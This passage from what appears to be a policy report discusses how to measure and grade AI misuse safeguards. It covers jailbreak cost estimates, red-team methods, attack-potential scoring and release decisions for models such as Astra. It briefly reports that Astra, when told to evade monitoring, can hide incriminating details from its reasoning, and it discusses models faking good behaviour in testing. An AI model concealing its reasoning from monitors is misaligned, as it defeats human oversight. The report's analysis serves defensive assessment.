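| Weighted average | | 0.14% | 1.55% | 0.475% |

Someone who persists for three months with a protected model has the same 0.5% chance as someone who spends one month with an unprotected model. Twelve months with the protected model gives the same chance as four months with the unprotected one, which the example assumes is 2.5%.

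Each average weights every group's success rate by its share of actors. Without AI, for example, the average is 0.5 × 0% + 0.4 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 1% = 0.14%. The unprotected model adds 1.55 − 0.14 = 1.41 percentage points to the average chance of success, and the protected one adds 0.475 − 0.14 = 0.335. The safeguards therefore reduce uplift by about 76%.

The decision also depends on the number of attempts and the damage from each, which don't affect that percentage. With 300 attempts a year, the unprotected model would cause about 4.2 extra successful attacks a year, and the protected one about 1.0. If each successful attack killed 1,000 people, the protected model would still add about 1,000 expected deaths a year. A developer with a threshold of 100 expected deaths a year would have to cut the remaining uplift by nine-tenths, even after removing three-quarters of the original uplift.

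The safeguards reduce uplift by 90% for people who persist for one month, but by only 62.5% for those who persist for twelve. As a result, the most persistent tenth of actors account for about 45% of the uplift that remains. If 20% persisted for a year and 30% for three months, the remaining uplift would be a third higher. The assessor should therefore take particular care in estimating how many people are that persistent, although they may be the hardest to find out about.

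### Six assumptions

The model depends on six assumptions. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that some are false but argue that a developer can make them all conservative, so that any error would overstate the risk.

1. A novice can cause large-scale harm only by investing at least two weeks.
2. A fixed number of attempts occur each year, spread evenly over time.
3. Each attempt is independent of the others.
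4. The assistant affects risk only through the time that an attempt requires.
5. Novices make the same requests, in the same order, as they would to an unprotected assistant, and simply spend longer on evasion.
6. Novices aim for a fixed number of answers a day and gain little from more.

The second assumption looks doubtful if an AI model makes attacks seem easier, since more people may then try. A developer can allow for this by choosing a higher number of attempts, but should do so only for the situation with AI. Raising the number in both situations would also raise the baseline that the risk model subtracts.

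If each person's chance of success is estimated correctly, dependence between attempts doesn't change the expected number of successes, but it can make the worst year worse. When fifty people copy one published jailbreak, many of them may succeed in the same month. A developer concerned about catastrophe should assess that possibility separately, for example by simulating the sudden appearance of a jailbreak.

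The fifth assumption could be wrong in either direction. A novice may ask the AI only about the few steps where they are stuck, in which case the safeguards delay them less than the risk model predicts. Or they may ask badly, get partial answers and waste weeks in the laboratory. The main evaluation guards against the first problem by letting testers attempt the requests in any order, so they can start with the easiest.

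### The safety case

The uplift estimate is one part of a larger argument. Clymer and colleagues set this out as a safety case, a tree of claims in which each claim rests on those beneath it:

- The assistant doesn't raise the risk of a given class of harm above the threshold T.
  - The only way it could do so is by helping novices along pathway Y.
  - While the safeguards and response policies are in place, the risk through pathway Y stays below T.
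    - The developer will correct problems within a month of seeing the risk rise towards T.
    - The evaluations give an upper bound on the risk a month ahead.
    - That bound is below T.
  - The developer will keep the safeguards in place and effective.

A critic can use the tree to see where to object. For example, the claim about an upper bound depends on representative test requests, testers who are better than real novices, and safeguards in the test that are no stronger than those in use. It also requires the model to behave in the test as it does for customers. Clymer and colleagues argued in May 2025 that models did not appear able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to pass safety testing. A developer would need new evidence to make that argument for a newer model.

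The claim that only novices matter is also weaker for newer models, because they may help sophisticated users too. The developer would need to extend the case to more capable actors, using different testers, account costs and estimates of persistence.

AISI, some of whose staff helped to write the paper, calls the method one concrete pathway but not the only one. Its main advantage is that a developer can base a decision on the hours the red team needed. Without such a model, a developer that finds that evading its safeguards takes 142 hours has to decide by intuition whether that is enough. The remaining objections concern how far to trust the resulting estimate.

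### Guessed parameters

Experts have to guess most of the inputs, and their guesses can be poor. A randomised trial by Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, measured something close to p_none and p_pre. The 153 novices in the trial had the necessary laboratory materials and eight weeks to complete three tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Some could use only the internet, while others could also use language models from mid-2025, including some with biosecurity safeguards removed. The success rates were 6.6% without the models and 5.2% with them, a difference that was not statistically significant.

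Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked 77 people to predict these results, as reported in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The median forecast was a success rate of 12% without the models and 27% with them. Virologists did worst, with median forecasts of 30% and 40%. Superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, came closest with 8% and 16%, but they too expected the models to double the success rate.

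The forecasters overestimated success with AI, which makes the safety case more cautious. But they also overestimated success without AI, which makes it less cautious because the uplift model subtracts that estimate. A developer also cannot assume that experts will keep erring in the same direction. Models have improved greatly since mid-2025, and a repeat of the trial might find a real effect.

Estimates of the overall risk vary far more. Parry and colleagues asked the same people for the probability that humans would cause a disease outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median was 0.3%, but the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. Two estimates of the effect of AI published by GovAI are closer to each other. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median expert put the annual risk of a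 human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if models gained certain capabilities. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* estimated an increase from 0.15% to 1.0%, or 12,000 additional expected deaths a year. The agreement is only mildly reassuring, because both estimates rely on judgement and the reviewers of the second reported high uncertainty.

The assessor can at least include this uncertainty in the final estimate. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) fits a probability distribution to each expert's estimates, then draws thousands of random combinations and calculates the risk for each (Monte Carlo simulation). In the worked case, if the number of attempts could be anywhere from 30 to 3,000 a year, the protected model would cause between 0.1 and 10 extra successful attacks. Reporting "about one" would hide that range, so it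 is more useful to report the probability that the risk exceeds T.

Choosing a pessimistic value for every input is simpler, but the pessimism compounds. If six inputs multiply together and the developer doubles each to be safe, the estimated risk rises 64-fold. Clymer and colleagues warn that overly conservative evaluations could "cry wolf" and burden companies unnecessarily. An assessor can avoid some of this overestimation by using pessimistic values only for the inputs the decision depends on and best estimates for the rest.

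### Fast harms and costs other than time

The model suits slow projects because it assumes that delay discourages people or exhausts their patience. Safeguards that lengthen an attack from three hours to nine hardly make it less likely, and under the first assumption an attack like this wouldn't count as an attempt.

The assumption that AI matters only through time also fits cyberattacks poorly. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) built nine models of cyber risk and found uplift from the AI systems of the day in seven. The number of attackers, the number of attempts, the chance of success and the damage per attack all contributed, and none dominated. A model that changes only the success rate for a given amount of time would miss some of this uplift.

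An estimate in hours can understate the protection, because it leaves out deterrents that may matter more to people than lost time. If each ban carried a 5% chance that the police would identify the user, the attacker who lost 50 accounts would have a 92% chance of being identified. The time needed also depends on the group. A task that takes one person 200 hours takes a team of ten about 20, if they can divide it. For adversaries other than a lone novice, an assessor should report time, money and the risk of being identified separately instead of converting everything into hours.

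Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, take a simpler approach that doesn't rely on delay. They estimate the expected harm if anyone could use the model through a public API, then multiply it by an exposure factor for each other type of release. The factor is 1 for public access, less than 1 for restricted access, and possibly more than 1 for openly released weights. For a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, they estimate that a public API would lead to about $68 billion of extra cyber harm a year. To bring that below $1 billion, restricted access would have to reduce exposure to about 1.5% of the public level.

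This method can cover fast attacks, and it shows that a 76% reduction in risk would be far from enough. However, the dollar figure is shaky because it scales with an estimate of global cybercrime losses that has a tenfold range, and it leaves out any benefit from defenders using AI. About 73% of the figure comes from commodity crime such as phishing and common malware, where automated defences are probably strongest.

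The exposure figures have even less evidence behind them. Anterola and colleagues call them uncited priors, meaning their own starting guesses, and list what an audit would have to measure to replace them: how often identity checks accept false applicants, how often attackers evade monitoring, how often jailbreaks succeed, how often thieves take over accounts, and how secure the weights are. An assessor who has tested each layer will have most of these numbers. To combine them into one exposure figure, the assessor still needs evidence of how the layers fail together, because multiplying the numbers would again assume that the layers fail independently.

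## Grading the whole stack for each class of adversary

An estimate such as 1,000 expected deaths a year depends heavily on guesses about how many people will attempt an attack. A grade can leave those guesses out by rating the safeguards on how much a given class of adversary would have to spend to get past them, which testers can measure more directly.

### How other fields tie a grade to an attacker

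Under the Common Criteria, an international standard for certifying products such as smart cards, evaluators score each successful attack on five factors and call the total its attack potential. GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry body for secure chips, lists maximum scores of 19 for time, 8 for expertise, 11 for knowledge of the product, 10 for opportunity and 9 for equipment.

| Factor | Low | Middle | High |
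|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Up to a week: 1 | Up to a month: 4; up to three months: 10 | Over six months: 19 |
| Expertise | Layperson: 0 | Proficient: 3; expert: 6 | Several kinds of expert: 8 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public: 0 | Restricted: 3; sensitive: 7 | Critical: 11 |
| Opportunity | Unlimited: 0 | Easy: 1; moderate: 4 | Difficult: 10 |
| Equipment | Standard: 0 | Specialised: 4; bespoke: 7 | Several bespoke tools: 9 |

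An attack that scores below 10 needs only Basic potential. Enhanced-Basic starts at 10, Moderate at 14 and High at 20, and a score of 25 or more is beyond High. The easiest successful attack determines the product's rating. If that attack needs Moderate potential, the product resists only attackers with Enhanced-Basic potential or less.

Suppose an expert needs three weeks and about 50 accounts to find a universal jailbreak for a hosted model, using public information and an ordinary computer. The three weeks score 4 and the expertise scores 6. Needing so many accounts makes the opportunity moderate, which adds 4 and brings the total to 14, so the service resists Enhanced-Basic attackers. If the expert already had hundreds of accounts, opportunity would score about 1 and the total would be 11. The same service, unchanged, would then resist only Basic attackers.

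The score also changes once somebody publishes the jailbreak. A layperson could copy it within a week using an easily opened account, which would score a total of 2. The Joint Interpretation Library's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2024) gives separate scores for finding an attack and using it, then adds them because a complete attack includes both. That sum fits an attacker who works alone, but it overstates the difficulty for a novice who copies a published jailbreak.

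GlobalPlatform raises similar problems for connected devices. In its slides, it calls the scaling of attacks catastrophic and notes that existing methods don't really consider attacks with several parts. A hosted model has both problems, but its developer can patch it within hours, while smart cards are often impossible to update.

Ruiz Gualda (2009) pointed out in *The public domain and the CEM attack potential mismatch* that developers use the number to describe the attackers they assume, while evaluators use the same number to describe the resistance they find. An AI assessment needs to describe both the assumed attackers and the resistance found.

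IEC 62443, a series of standards for industrial control systems such as those in power stations, starts from a description of the attacker. The security levels RAND proposed for protecting model weights against theft do too.

| Level | IEC 62443: protection against | RAND: likely to stop |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Casual or accidental violations | Amateurs (OC1) |
| 2 | Deliberate attacks with simple means, few resources, general skills and low motivation | Professional opportunists (OC2) |
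| 3 | Sophisticated attacks with moderate resources, skills specific to these systems and moderate motivation | Crime syndicates and insiders (OC3) |
| 4 | Sophisticated attacks with extensive resources, skills specific to these systems and high motivation | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions (OC4) |
| 5 | No such level | Top-priority operations by the most capable states (OC5) |

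IEC 62443 has two features that an AI scale could copy. It separates the level an owner wants, the level a product could provide and the level the installed system achieves. It also lets the owner state a level for each of seven requirements, so a plant might have level 3 for authentication and level 1 for timely response to incidents.

RAND set out security measures for each level, but it matched them to attackers by expert judgement rather than by trying to steal weights from companies that used them. A company can therefore have every measure on the list and still not know how long a crime syndicate would need to steal its weights. The Common Criteria come closer to measuring strength, because the score describes an attack that an evaluator has devised or carried out.

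### What AI developers' own levels promise

AI developers mostly define their levels by what the model can do. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the nonprofit evaluator METR, compares the policies of twelve companies. Most set capability thresholds and require stronger protection for a model that crosses one. In the process the Frontier Model Forum describes, the developer tests the model's capabilities, then judges whether the safeguards leave an acceptable risk. That judgment depends partly on how the developer will release the model and on risks elsewhere.

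Anthropic's AI Safety Levels (ASLs) are sets of safeguards that become stricter as models become more dangerous. They are part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3.3 of which took effect on 26 May 2026. According to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the ASL-3 deployment standard is mainly about chemical and biological weapons and people with relatively modest resources and expertise. That covers the lone novice and perhaps some skilled individuals. In an earlier version, Anthropic described the people it was worried about as having basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree.

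Anthropic counts all four layers towards its protection, listing classifiers, access controls, safety training and offline monitoring for Claude Fable 5. Earlier versions of its policy required red-teaming to show that realistic attackers were highly unlikely to get dangerous help consistently, but did not specify how many hours or dollars an attack must require. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) praises the framework as comparatively detailed, but recommends that Anthropic replace qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones tied to risk.

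The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels, High and Critical. According to The Decoder, models at the High level need safeguards before release, and those at the Critical level also need them during development. An internal Safety Advisory Group judges whether the safeguards are good enough, and management makes the final decision.

The actors in scope depend on the field. In biology, the High level concerns help for novices with known threats. In cybersecurity, the levels describe targets and tasks instead of people. Under OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model can reach Critical by finding and exploiting unknown flaws, which Astra can do, or by planning and carrying out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

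When it designated Astra as Critical in September 2026, OpenAI wrote that its safeguards must "robustly prevent malicious actors" from using the model for such work. It didn't distinguish amateurs from intelligence agencies. It listed refusals, system-level classifiers, and offline detection with disruption of threats as layers of protection. It also limited access to advanced cyber work. The company published test results but no score the safeguards had to reach. Its standard was that they "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm.

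*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the April 2025 version, had anticipated this problem. It objects that the document isn't much of a commitment without a stated level of assurance, and that OpenAI had not yet worked out its response to Critical capabilities. The company then had to work it out quickly. On 7 August it announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, and by 1 September it had concluded that Astra was Critical and that the safeguards were sufficient for release. OpenAI was also rewriting the framework in August, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, includes risk tiers for cyber offence, CBRN weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

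Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (17 April 2026) identifies capability levels at which a model could pose severe risks without further mitigations. In version 3.0 (September 2025), the level for CBRN weapons concerned help to actors with low to medium resources. That version recommended protecting model weights from theft in line with RAND's attacker-based security levels. For misuse of the hosted model, it relied on a safety case that a governance body had to approve. A safety case can cover all the layers and include measurements of their strength, but it gives outsiders no common number to compare.

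| | Actors in scope | Layers that count | How strength is judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, ASL-3 | Mainly people with modest resources and expertise | All four | Red-teaming, without a published pass mark |
| OpenAI, High and Critical | Novices for High in biology; no class for Critical in cyber | All four | Published tests and internal judgement, without a published pass mark |
| Google DeepMind | Low- to medium-resourced actors for CBRN weapons | Whatever the safety case includes | A safety case, reviewed internally |

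All three companies measure some of their safeguards, so their levels are more than lists. But a customer can't use the levels to tell which company's service would resist a criminal group longer. "ASL-3" and "High" mainly mean that a model is dangerous enough to need a certain kind of protection.

### A US proposal for common hazard levels

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, a US policy proposal from November 2026, would replace each company's own levels with a national scale. The standards agency NIST, the Department of Energy's laboratories, and defence, intelligence and health agencies would set hazard levels for AI and the safeguards each level requires. The scale would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The agencies would test it against real incidents and publish it within six months, with a plan for carrying it out.

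The proposal cites two models for the scale. The Department of Energy sorts nuclear facilities by how serious the consequences of a release could be if nothing limited it. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention assigns laboratory work on dangerous microbes to one of four biosafety levels, each with its own equipment and procedures. In both cases, an inspector can look up what a facility must have.

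A common scale would make it harder for a company to choose a lenient definition of "dangerous". Regulators could also use it to identify which models need attention first. But nuclear and biosafety levels deal largely with accidents, while AI misuse involves people who look for the weakest route and change their methods when one fails. If the agencies copied the older scales closely, they might require a filter and an identity check at a certain hazard level without requiring either to be effective.

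The proposal partly addresses this by placing independent federal examiners inside the companies. With full access to facilities and models, they would test whether the safeguards match each model's risk and protect it from theft and misuse. They could also run planted-account tests that outsiders can't. But they would still need a definition of "match", and the proposal doesn't define classes of adversary or specify how hard evasion should be for each. A hazard level combined with a minimum safeguard grade for each class would fill this gap.

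### Public scores cover only parts of the stack

Several organisations already publish scores that look like safeguard grades. *Toward a safer future*, published by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis on 1 December 2026, introduces an index of how well models refuse harmful requests while answering harmless ones. The index combines four public tests with a new one that uses common adversarial techniques. It is useful for comparing refusals, but it doesn't cover identity checks or what happens to an account after a request.

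The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, from the AI security company Gray Swan, gives the chance that a jailbreak attempt breaks a model's safeguards. For chemical weapons, that chance was 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made ten would have about a 44% chance of breaking Neon's safeguards at least once, and about a 13% chance for Astra's. A real attacker might lose their account before the tenth attempt, or might find a method that works every time.

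FAR.AI's leaderboard uses a more suitable unit, the dollar cost of a reliable jailbreak. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* also launched a Minimal Standard for Safeguards, which includes only defences that some developers already use in production, so developers with weaker safeguards cannot reasonably claim that the measures are impractical. A composite grade would also have to include the cost of a false application to a vetted tier, which the leaderboard does not measure.

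Other scales grade individual jailbreaks. After redeploying Fable 5 in 2026, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale from 0 to 4. Assessors score four things:

- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of offensive task it works on
- how little effort it takes to turn into a working attack
- how easily an attacker can find or obtain it

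Graders add the scores to get a provisional level, which they can raise but not lower. Each level is several times more serious than the one below. If the jailbreak adds nothing to existing tools, scoring stops at level 0.

Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software, disclosed in December 2021. A jailbroken model that could have found Log4Shell before any other tool would have received a high level, but one that finds it today gets 0 because every scanner already detects it. Any safeguard grade also has to account for such changes in the available alternatives.

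Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* explains that Anthropic modelled the scale on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams use to rate software flaws. In November, the Frontier Model Forum proposed a similar system that grades capability gains, scope and ease of deployment (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*). A shared system could help settle disputes between developers and outside testers. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Gleave complains that developers contest the severity of reported jailbreaks and set the timetable for fixes themselves. Gleave leads FAR.AI, which reports such jailbreaks, so this is one side's view.

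A jailbreak score grades one vulnerability in the stack. It doesn't measure how much work went into finding it, or whether monitoring would catch a person who used it. As of early December 2026, no public scale appears to combine all four layers into a grade for each class of adversary.

### An illustrative composite level

The scale below is an invention, meant to show what such a grade would involve. It takes the cheapest route for each actor and compares its cost with what the actor can spend. The assessor would calculate it as follows, separately for each harm pathway:

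1. List the routes that each class of adversary could use to get a fixed amount of harmful help.
2. For each route, add the costs of the layers that the adversary must pass in sequence. If one jailbreak defeats both the refusals and the filter, count the work of finding it once. If a route avoids a layer, count nothing for that layer.
3. Discount for weak evidence. Keep the full cost if testers at least as capable as the adversary attacked the whole stack on that route. Divide it by 3 if the testers were less capable or attacked the layers separately, and by 10 if the figure is only expert judgement.
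4. Choose the route with the lowest discounted cost.
5. Express that cost as a share of the adversary's budget. Do this separately for time and money, and use whichever share is larger.

| Level | Cost of the cheapest route |
|---|---|
| 0 | Less than 1% of the adversary's budget |
| 1 | 1% to 10% |
| 2 | 10% to 100% |
| 3 | One to ten times the budget |
| 4 | More than ten times the budget |

The discounts for weak evidence come before the choice of route because they can change which route is easiest. A route that one expert guesses would take 500 hours may be easier for an attacker than one that took capable testers 100 hours.

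The tenfold steps are deliberately coarse. Red-team results depend on who took part and on luck, so a scale with twenty levels would imply precision that the tests don't have. The divisors 3 and 10 are judgements too. An assessor could replace them with values estimated by comparing past predictions with the results of later, stronger tests.

### The grid for one hypothetical deployment

Suppose a developer offers a hosted model that could help with a biological project. The lone novice can spend ten hours a week on evasion for six months, or about 250 hours. Two skilled people working half-time for six months have about 1,000 hours. Ten criminals working full-time for six months have about 10,000 hours, and a state team of 100 has about 200,000 hours in a year. Money isn't the limiting resource on any of the routes below, so the table gives only hours of work.

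For an ordinary account, the assessor arrives at these costs:

| Stage | Lone novice | Skilled individual or small group | Organised criminal group | State-backed team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Getting an account | 5 | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| Finding a jailbreak | 235 | 120 | 110 | 75 |
| Replacing banned accounts | 60 | 50 | 30 | 10 |
| Total | 300 | 175 | 150 | 100 |

Capable testers attacked the whole stack in the roles of the novice and the skilled group, so the assessor leaves those totals unchanged. The testers who played the criminal group lacked its tools, so the assessor divides its total of 150 hours by 3. Nobody could play the state convincingly, so experts estimated its total at 100 hours, which the assessor divides by 10.

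The developer then adds a vetted tier for biologists. Approved users face no filter on advanced biology, but the developer still reviews their accounts. Testers with real qualifications and a false purpose need 15 hours to prepare each application, and three in four applications succeed, so approval takes 20 hours on average. They spend another 40 hours disguising the project from reviewers. The skilled group can now get the harmful help in 60 hours, compared with 175 on an ordinary account.

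The novice gains nothing from the new tier. No tester with an invented career got approval in thirty attempts, but the sample is small, so the assessor cautiously assumes that one application in ten succeeds. Each application takes 40 hours, so approval alone would take 400 hours on average, and the novice is better off looking for a jailbreak.

| | Lone novice | Skilled individual or small group | Organised criminal group | State-backed team |
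|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hours available | 250 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 200,000 |
| Ordinary account, after discount | 300 | 175 | 50 | 10 |
| Level without the vetted tier | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Vetted account, after discount | 400 | 60 | 80 | 15 |
| Level with the vetted tier | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The new tier lowers the skilled group's level from 2 to 1 and leaves the other three unchanged. The criminals and the state could get into the tier through a front company or a recruited scientist, but they already have an easier route.

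The grid also shows where further work would help. Doubling the strength of the ordinary filter would not slow the skilled group, which no longer faces it. The developer could instead relax the filter only for the project described in a user's application. If disguising a different project then took 90 hours instead of 40, the fastest route would take 110 hours, and the level would return to 2. The change would also affect honest biologists whenever their work moved in a new direction.

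The novice's level 3 is close to the boundary with level 2. If this person could spare 15 hours a week instead of 10, 300 hours would fit within the budget and the level would drop to 2. It would also drop to 2 if the testers were less capable than assumed and the assessor had to divide by 3. An assessor should report this, because readers might otherwise assume that level 3 has a comfortable margin.

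Theft of the weights limits how high the grades can go. If the developer protects them at RAND's level 3, an OC4 operation with up to $10 million could probably steal them. A state team with that budget could then steal them whenever misusing the hosted service became more expensive than theft. Since theft would cost at most the whole budget, better filters or identity checks could not raise the grade against the state team above level 2. Theft doesn't affect the current grade here because using the ordinary account is so much cheaper.

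### Adding scores

An old objection to scales that add points is that the sum of two ordinal scores has no clear meaning. Ordinal scores give an order without fixed distances, like first, second and third place in a race. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), Cox examined the common practice of combining a category for likelihood with a category for severity, and showed that typical matrices can reliably compare only a small fraction of pairs of hazards and can rate a smaller risk above a larger one. When likely hazards tend to be mild and severe ones rare, decisions that use the matrix can be worse than random.

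Attack potential has a related problem. An attack that takes a layperson four months with public information and unlimited access scores 13. One that takes an expert a week with sensitive inside information scores 14, which puts it in a higher band and counts it as the harder attack. But which attack is harder depends on the attacker, since a patient novice could carry out only the first and an expert insider would much prefer the second.

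Adding points can be valid if each point multiplies the cost or severity by the same factor, because adding logarithms multiplies the underlying quantities. Anthropic intends its CJS levels to be exponential, but nobody has shown that one extra point for discoverability raises the danger as much as one extra point for capability gain. The rule that scoring stops when the gain is zero is a sensible fix, since a plain sum would give several points to a well-known jailbreak that adds no capability.

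The composite level avoids most of this objection because it adds up hours and assigns a level only at the end. But a stack that takes 11% of an attacker's budget to defeat and one that takes 95% both get level 2, although an attacker would find the difference enormous. Hours of different people's work also aren't fully interchangeable. The assessor should therefore publish the estimated hours next to the level, with a range if the tests support one.

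### Reporting a profile

The four levels in the example are 3, 1, 0 and 0, which average to 1. Reporting only the average would hide both the protection against novices and the lack of it against criminals. It would also treat the four classes as equally common and dangerous. Using the lowest level would be safer, but nearly every hosted model would get 0 because of the state column. Developers could then improve their protection against novices without changing the grade.

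IEC 62443's practice of stating several levels side by side works better. For the hypothetical deployment, the assessor might report this profile:

| Adversary | Level | Cheapest route | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lone novice | 3, close to 2 | Ordinary account | More capable testers attacked the whole stack |
| Skilled individual or small group | 1 | Vetted account | Testers with equivalent qualifications |
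| Organised criminal group | 0 | Ordinary account | Less capable testers; cost divided by 3 |
| State-backed team | 0 | Ordinary account | Expert judgement; cost divided by 10 |

A profile also lets readers apply their own priorities. A regulator worried about biological misuse by novices would look at the top row, while a bank reading the cyber version of the grid would care more about the criminal group.

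Publishing the complete profile would show attackers where to start, because one column lists the easiest route. A public version could leave that column out and still give the level and the quality of the evidence. Regulators, independent examiners and perhaps large customers could receive the complete profile. A developer that publishes only the favourable rows would mislead readers, so the public version should include all four classes of adversary.

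### Building to the grade

Once a grade affects sales or permission to release a model, developers will work to improve the grade, which may not improve the safeguards. A developer could train its filter on the requests in the test set or slow account replacement during testing. It could also strengthen the defenses on each route only enough to reach level 2, or move a risky feature to a product outside the assessment.

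Lists of required measures are especially easy to satisfy on paper, since even a poor filter counts as a filter. A grade based on the time and resources a successful attack takes is harder to game, because making attacks harder for capable, motivated testers is close to what the grade is meant to encourage. It also helps to keep the test items secret, as Gray Swan's benchmarks do, and to have someone other than the developer choose the testers and the attack routes. The assessor should write new requests for each round and include at least one route the developer didn't expect.

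There is some evidence that having to meet a set level can lead developers to build better safeguards. Anthropic says its policy gave it an incentive to develop stronger safeguards, including the increasingly accurate methods it needed to meet the ASL-3 deployment standard. This is a company's account of its own policy, but it is believable because the filters Anthropic published in 2025 and 2026 became much cheaper to run and refused far fewer harmless requests. A well-chosen grade could have the same effect on developers that have done less.

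### Adversaries beyond any grade

A high level in the state column would be impossible to justify, because no red team can convincingly imitate a state. RAND judged that protecting model weights against the most capable states would take substantially more investment over several years. Anthropic had hoped to coordinate with governments on safeguards that one company would struggle to put in place alone.

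When nobody has tested the stack against states, the best entry for the state column depends on what the assessor has reason to believe. If there is good reason to think the easiest route is well within a state's means, level 0 marked "expert judgement" is probably best. Otherwise, "not shown" is more accurate than any number. Leaving the column blank and explaining why is more honest than entering a 2 based on guesses, but a blank is easy to overlook, and some readers might think states were left out because they pose little danger.

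Safeguards with a level of 0 against a state can still be useful. The level measures only how hard the safeguards are to evade, and if monitoring exposes an operation halfway through, the state may lose its access and its secrecy. A developer that wants credit for this should report detection separately, for example as the share of realistic long operations that its monitors caught before the testers got what they needed.

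## Deciding on release and keeping the grade current

A developer can use a profile such as 3, 1, 0 and 0 to decide on release only if it has already set a minimum level for each class of adversary. Otherwise, it can choose minimums that the model happens to meet after seeing the results. The developer should base the minimums on the capability tests. If a model adds little to what a state's own specialists can do, level 0 against states may be acceptable. Level 0 is much harder to accept if the model finds unknown flaws faster than those specialists.

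### Release, restriction or delay

| Choice | When it fits | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Full release | The stack meets the minimum for every class of adversary the model would help | A mistake reaches everyone at once |
| Release with some capabilities held back | The shortfall is in one field, and filters can separate it from the rest | Legitimate users in that field lose out, and attackers may get around the filters |
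| Vetted users only | Filters can't separate the dangerous capability, but the vetting is strong | Few people benefit, and one stolen account may be enough for an attacker |
| Delay | No arrangement meets the minimums, or nobody has tested one | Defenders wait while open models catch up |

Vetted access can be riskier than public release. For the hypothetical biology model, adding a tier for vetted biologists lowered the level against skilled groups from 2 to 1. If the developer requires level 2, it can release the model to the public but should hold back the tier until it has narrowed the exemption to each applicant's project.

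A delay makes the release safer only if the developer uses the time to improve the safeguards, for example by training a better filter and repeating the red-team test. In cybersecurity, a delay can use up the period in which defenders have a better model than attackers, which is a reason to give vetted defenders access first.

When the evidence is thin, it makes sense to start with narrow access. The developer may lose some revenue by waiting to widen it, but restricting access after an attack can't undo the harm. *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind strengthened their safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that new models might help someone create biological weapons. By the same logic, a developer should treat an untested safeguard as one that may fail.

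### OpenAI releases Astra

OpenAI released Astra less than a month after suspecting that the model had reached its Critical cyber level. On 7 August 2026, when it could not rule that level out, OpenAI paused any internal work with Astra that didn't meet its new security requirements. It then delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened and tested the safeguards. On 3 September it released Astra to a limited set of organisations in Daybreak, its programme for vetted cyber users. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that paying ChatGPT customers and API developers would get access within days. OpenAI reserved advanced cyber work for a small group of testers at first, and it expected the safeguards to hinder legitimate users more than it ultimately intended.

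The company published substantial evidence of what the model can do. Without expert guidance, Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and built a working attack in 29 hours. That version of the browser lacked some of the usual protections, but Astra adapted the attack to the official release in another 12 hours. Irregular, an outside security lab, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, so the Critical rating may have been somewhat cautious.

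OpenAI published its jailbreak tests and figures showing how much its safeguards restricted Astra. On an ordinary account, Astra completed 2.4% of requests for proof-of-concept exploits, which are programs that demonstrate that a flaw is usable. With Daybreak Blue access it completed 92%, which shows why somebody might want to steal a Blue account. Even with that access, it fully completed only 3.5% of requests in a separate test of advanced cyber work. OpenAI designed these tests to check whether defenders could do their jobs, so they don't measure what an attacker would get by disguising requests.

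OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also disclosed that Astra, when told to evade monitoring, can sometimes keep incriminating details out of its written reasoning. OpenAI was mainly concerned about a misaligned model, but a human attacker could give the same instruction. In one test, a monitor that read only the reasoning missed some attacks, while one that also read the model's actions caught them all. An assessor should therefore check what each misuse monitor reads.

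It is harder to judge why OpenAI considered all this sufficient. The company assumed that some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model of this kind, and wanted attackers to need "considerable time and effort" to find one. That requirement is too vague for any test to show that it wasn't met. OpenAI's leadership relied on a fuller internal report that the company has not published. Releasing the model in stages was a sensible response to the published evidence, but outsiders can't confirm that the safeguards were strong enough. Each later extension of the advanced functions is also a release decision that needs its own evidence.

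### Anthropic pauses general release

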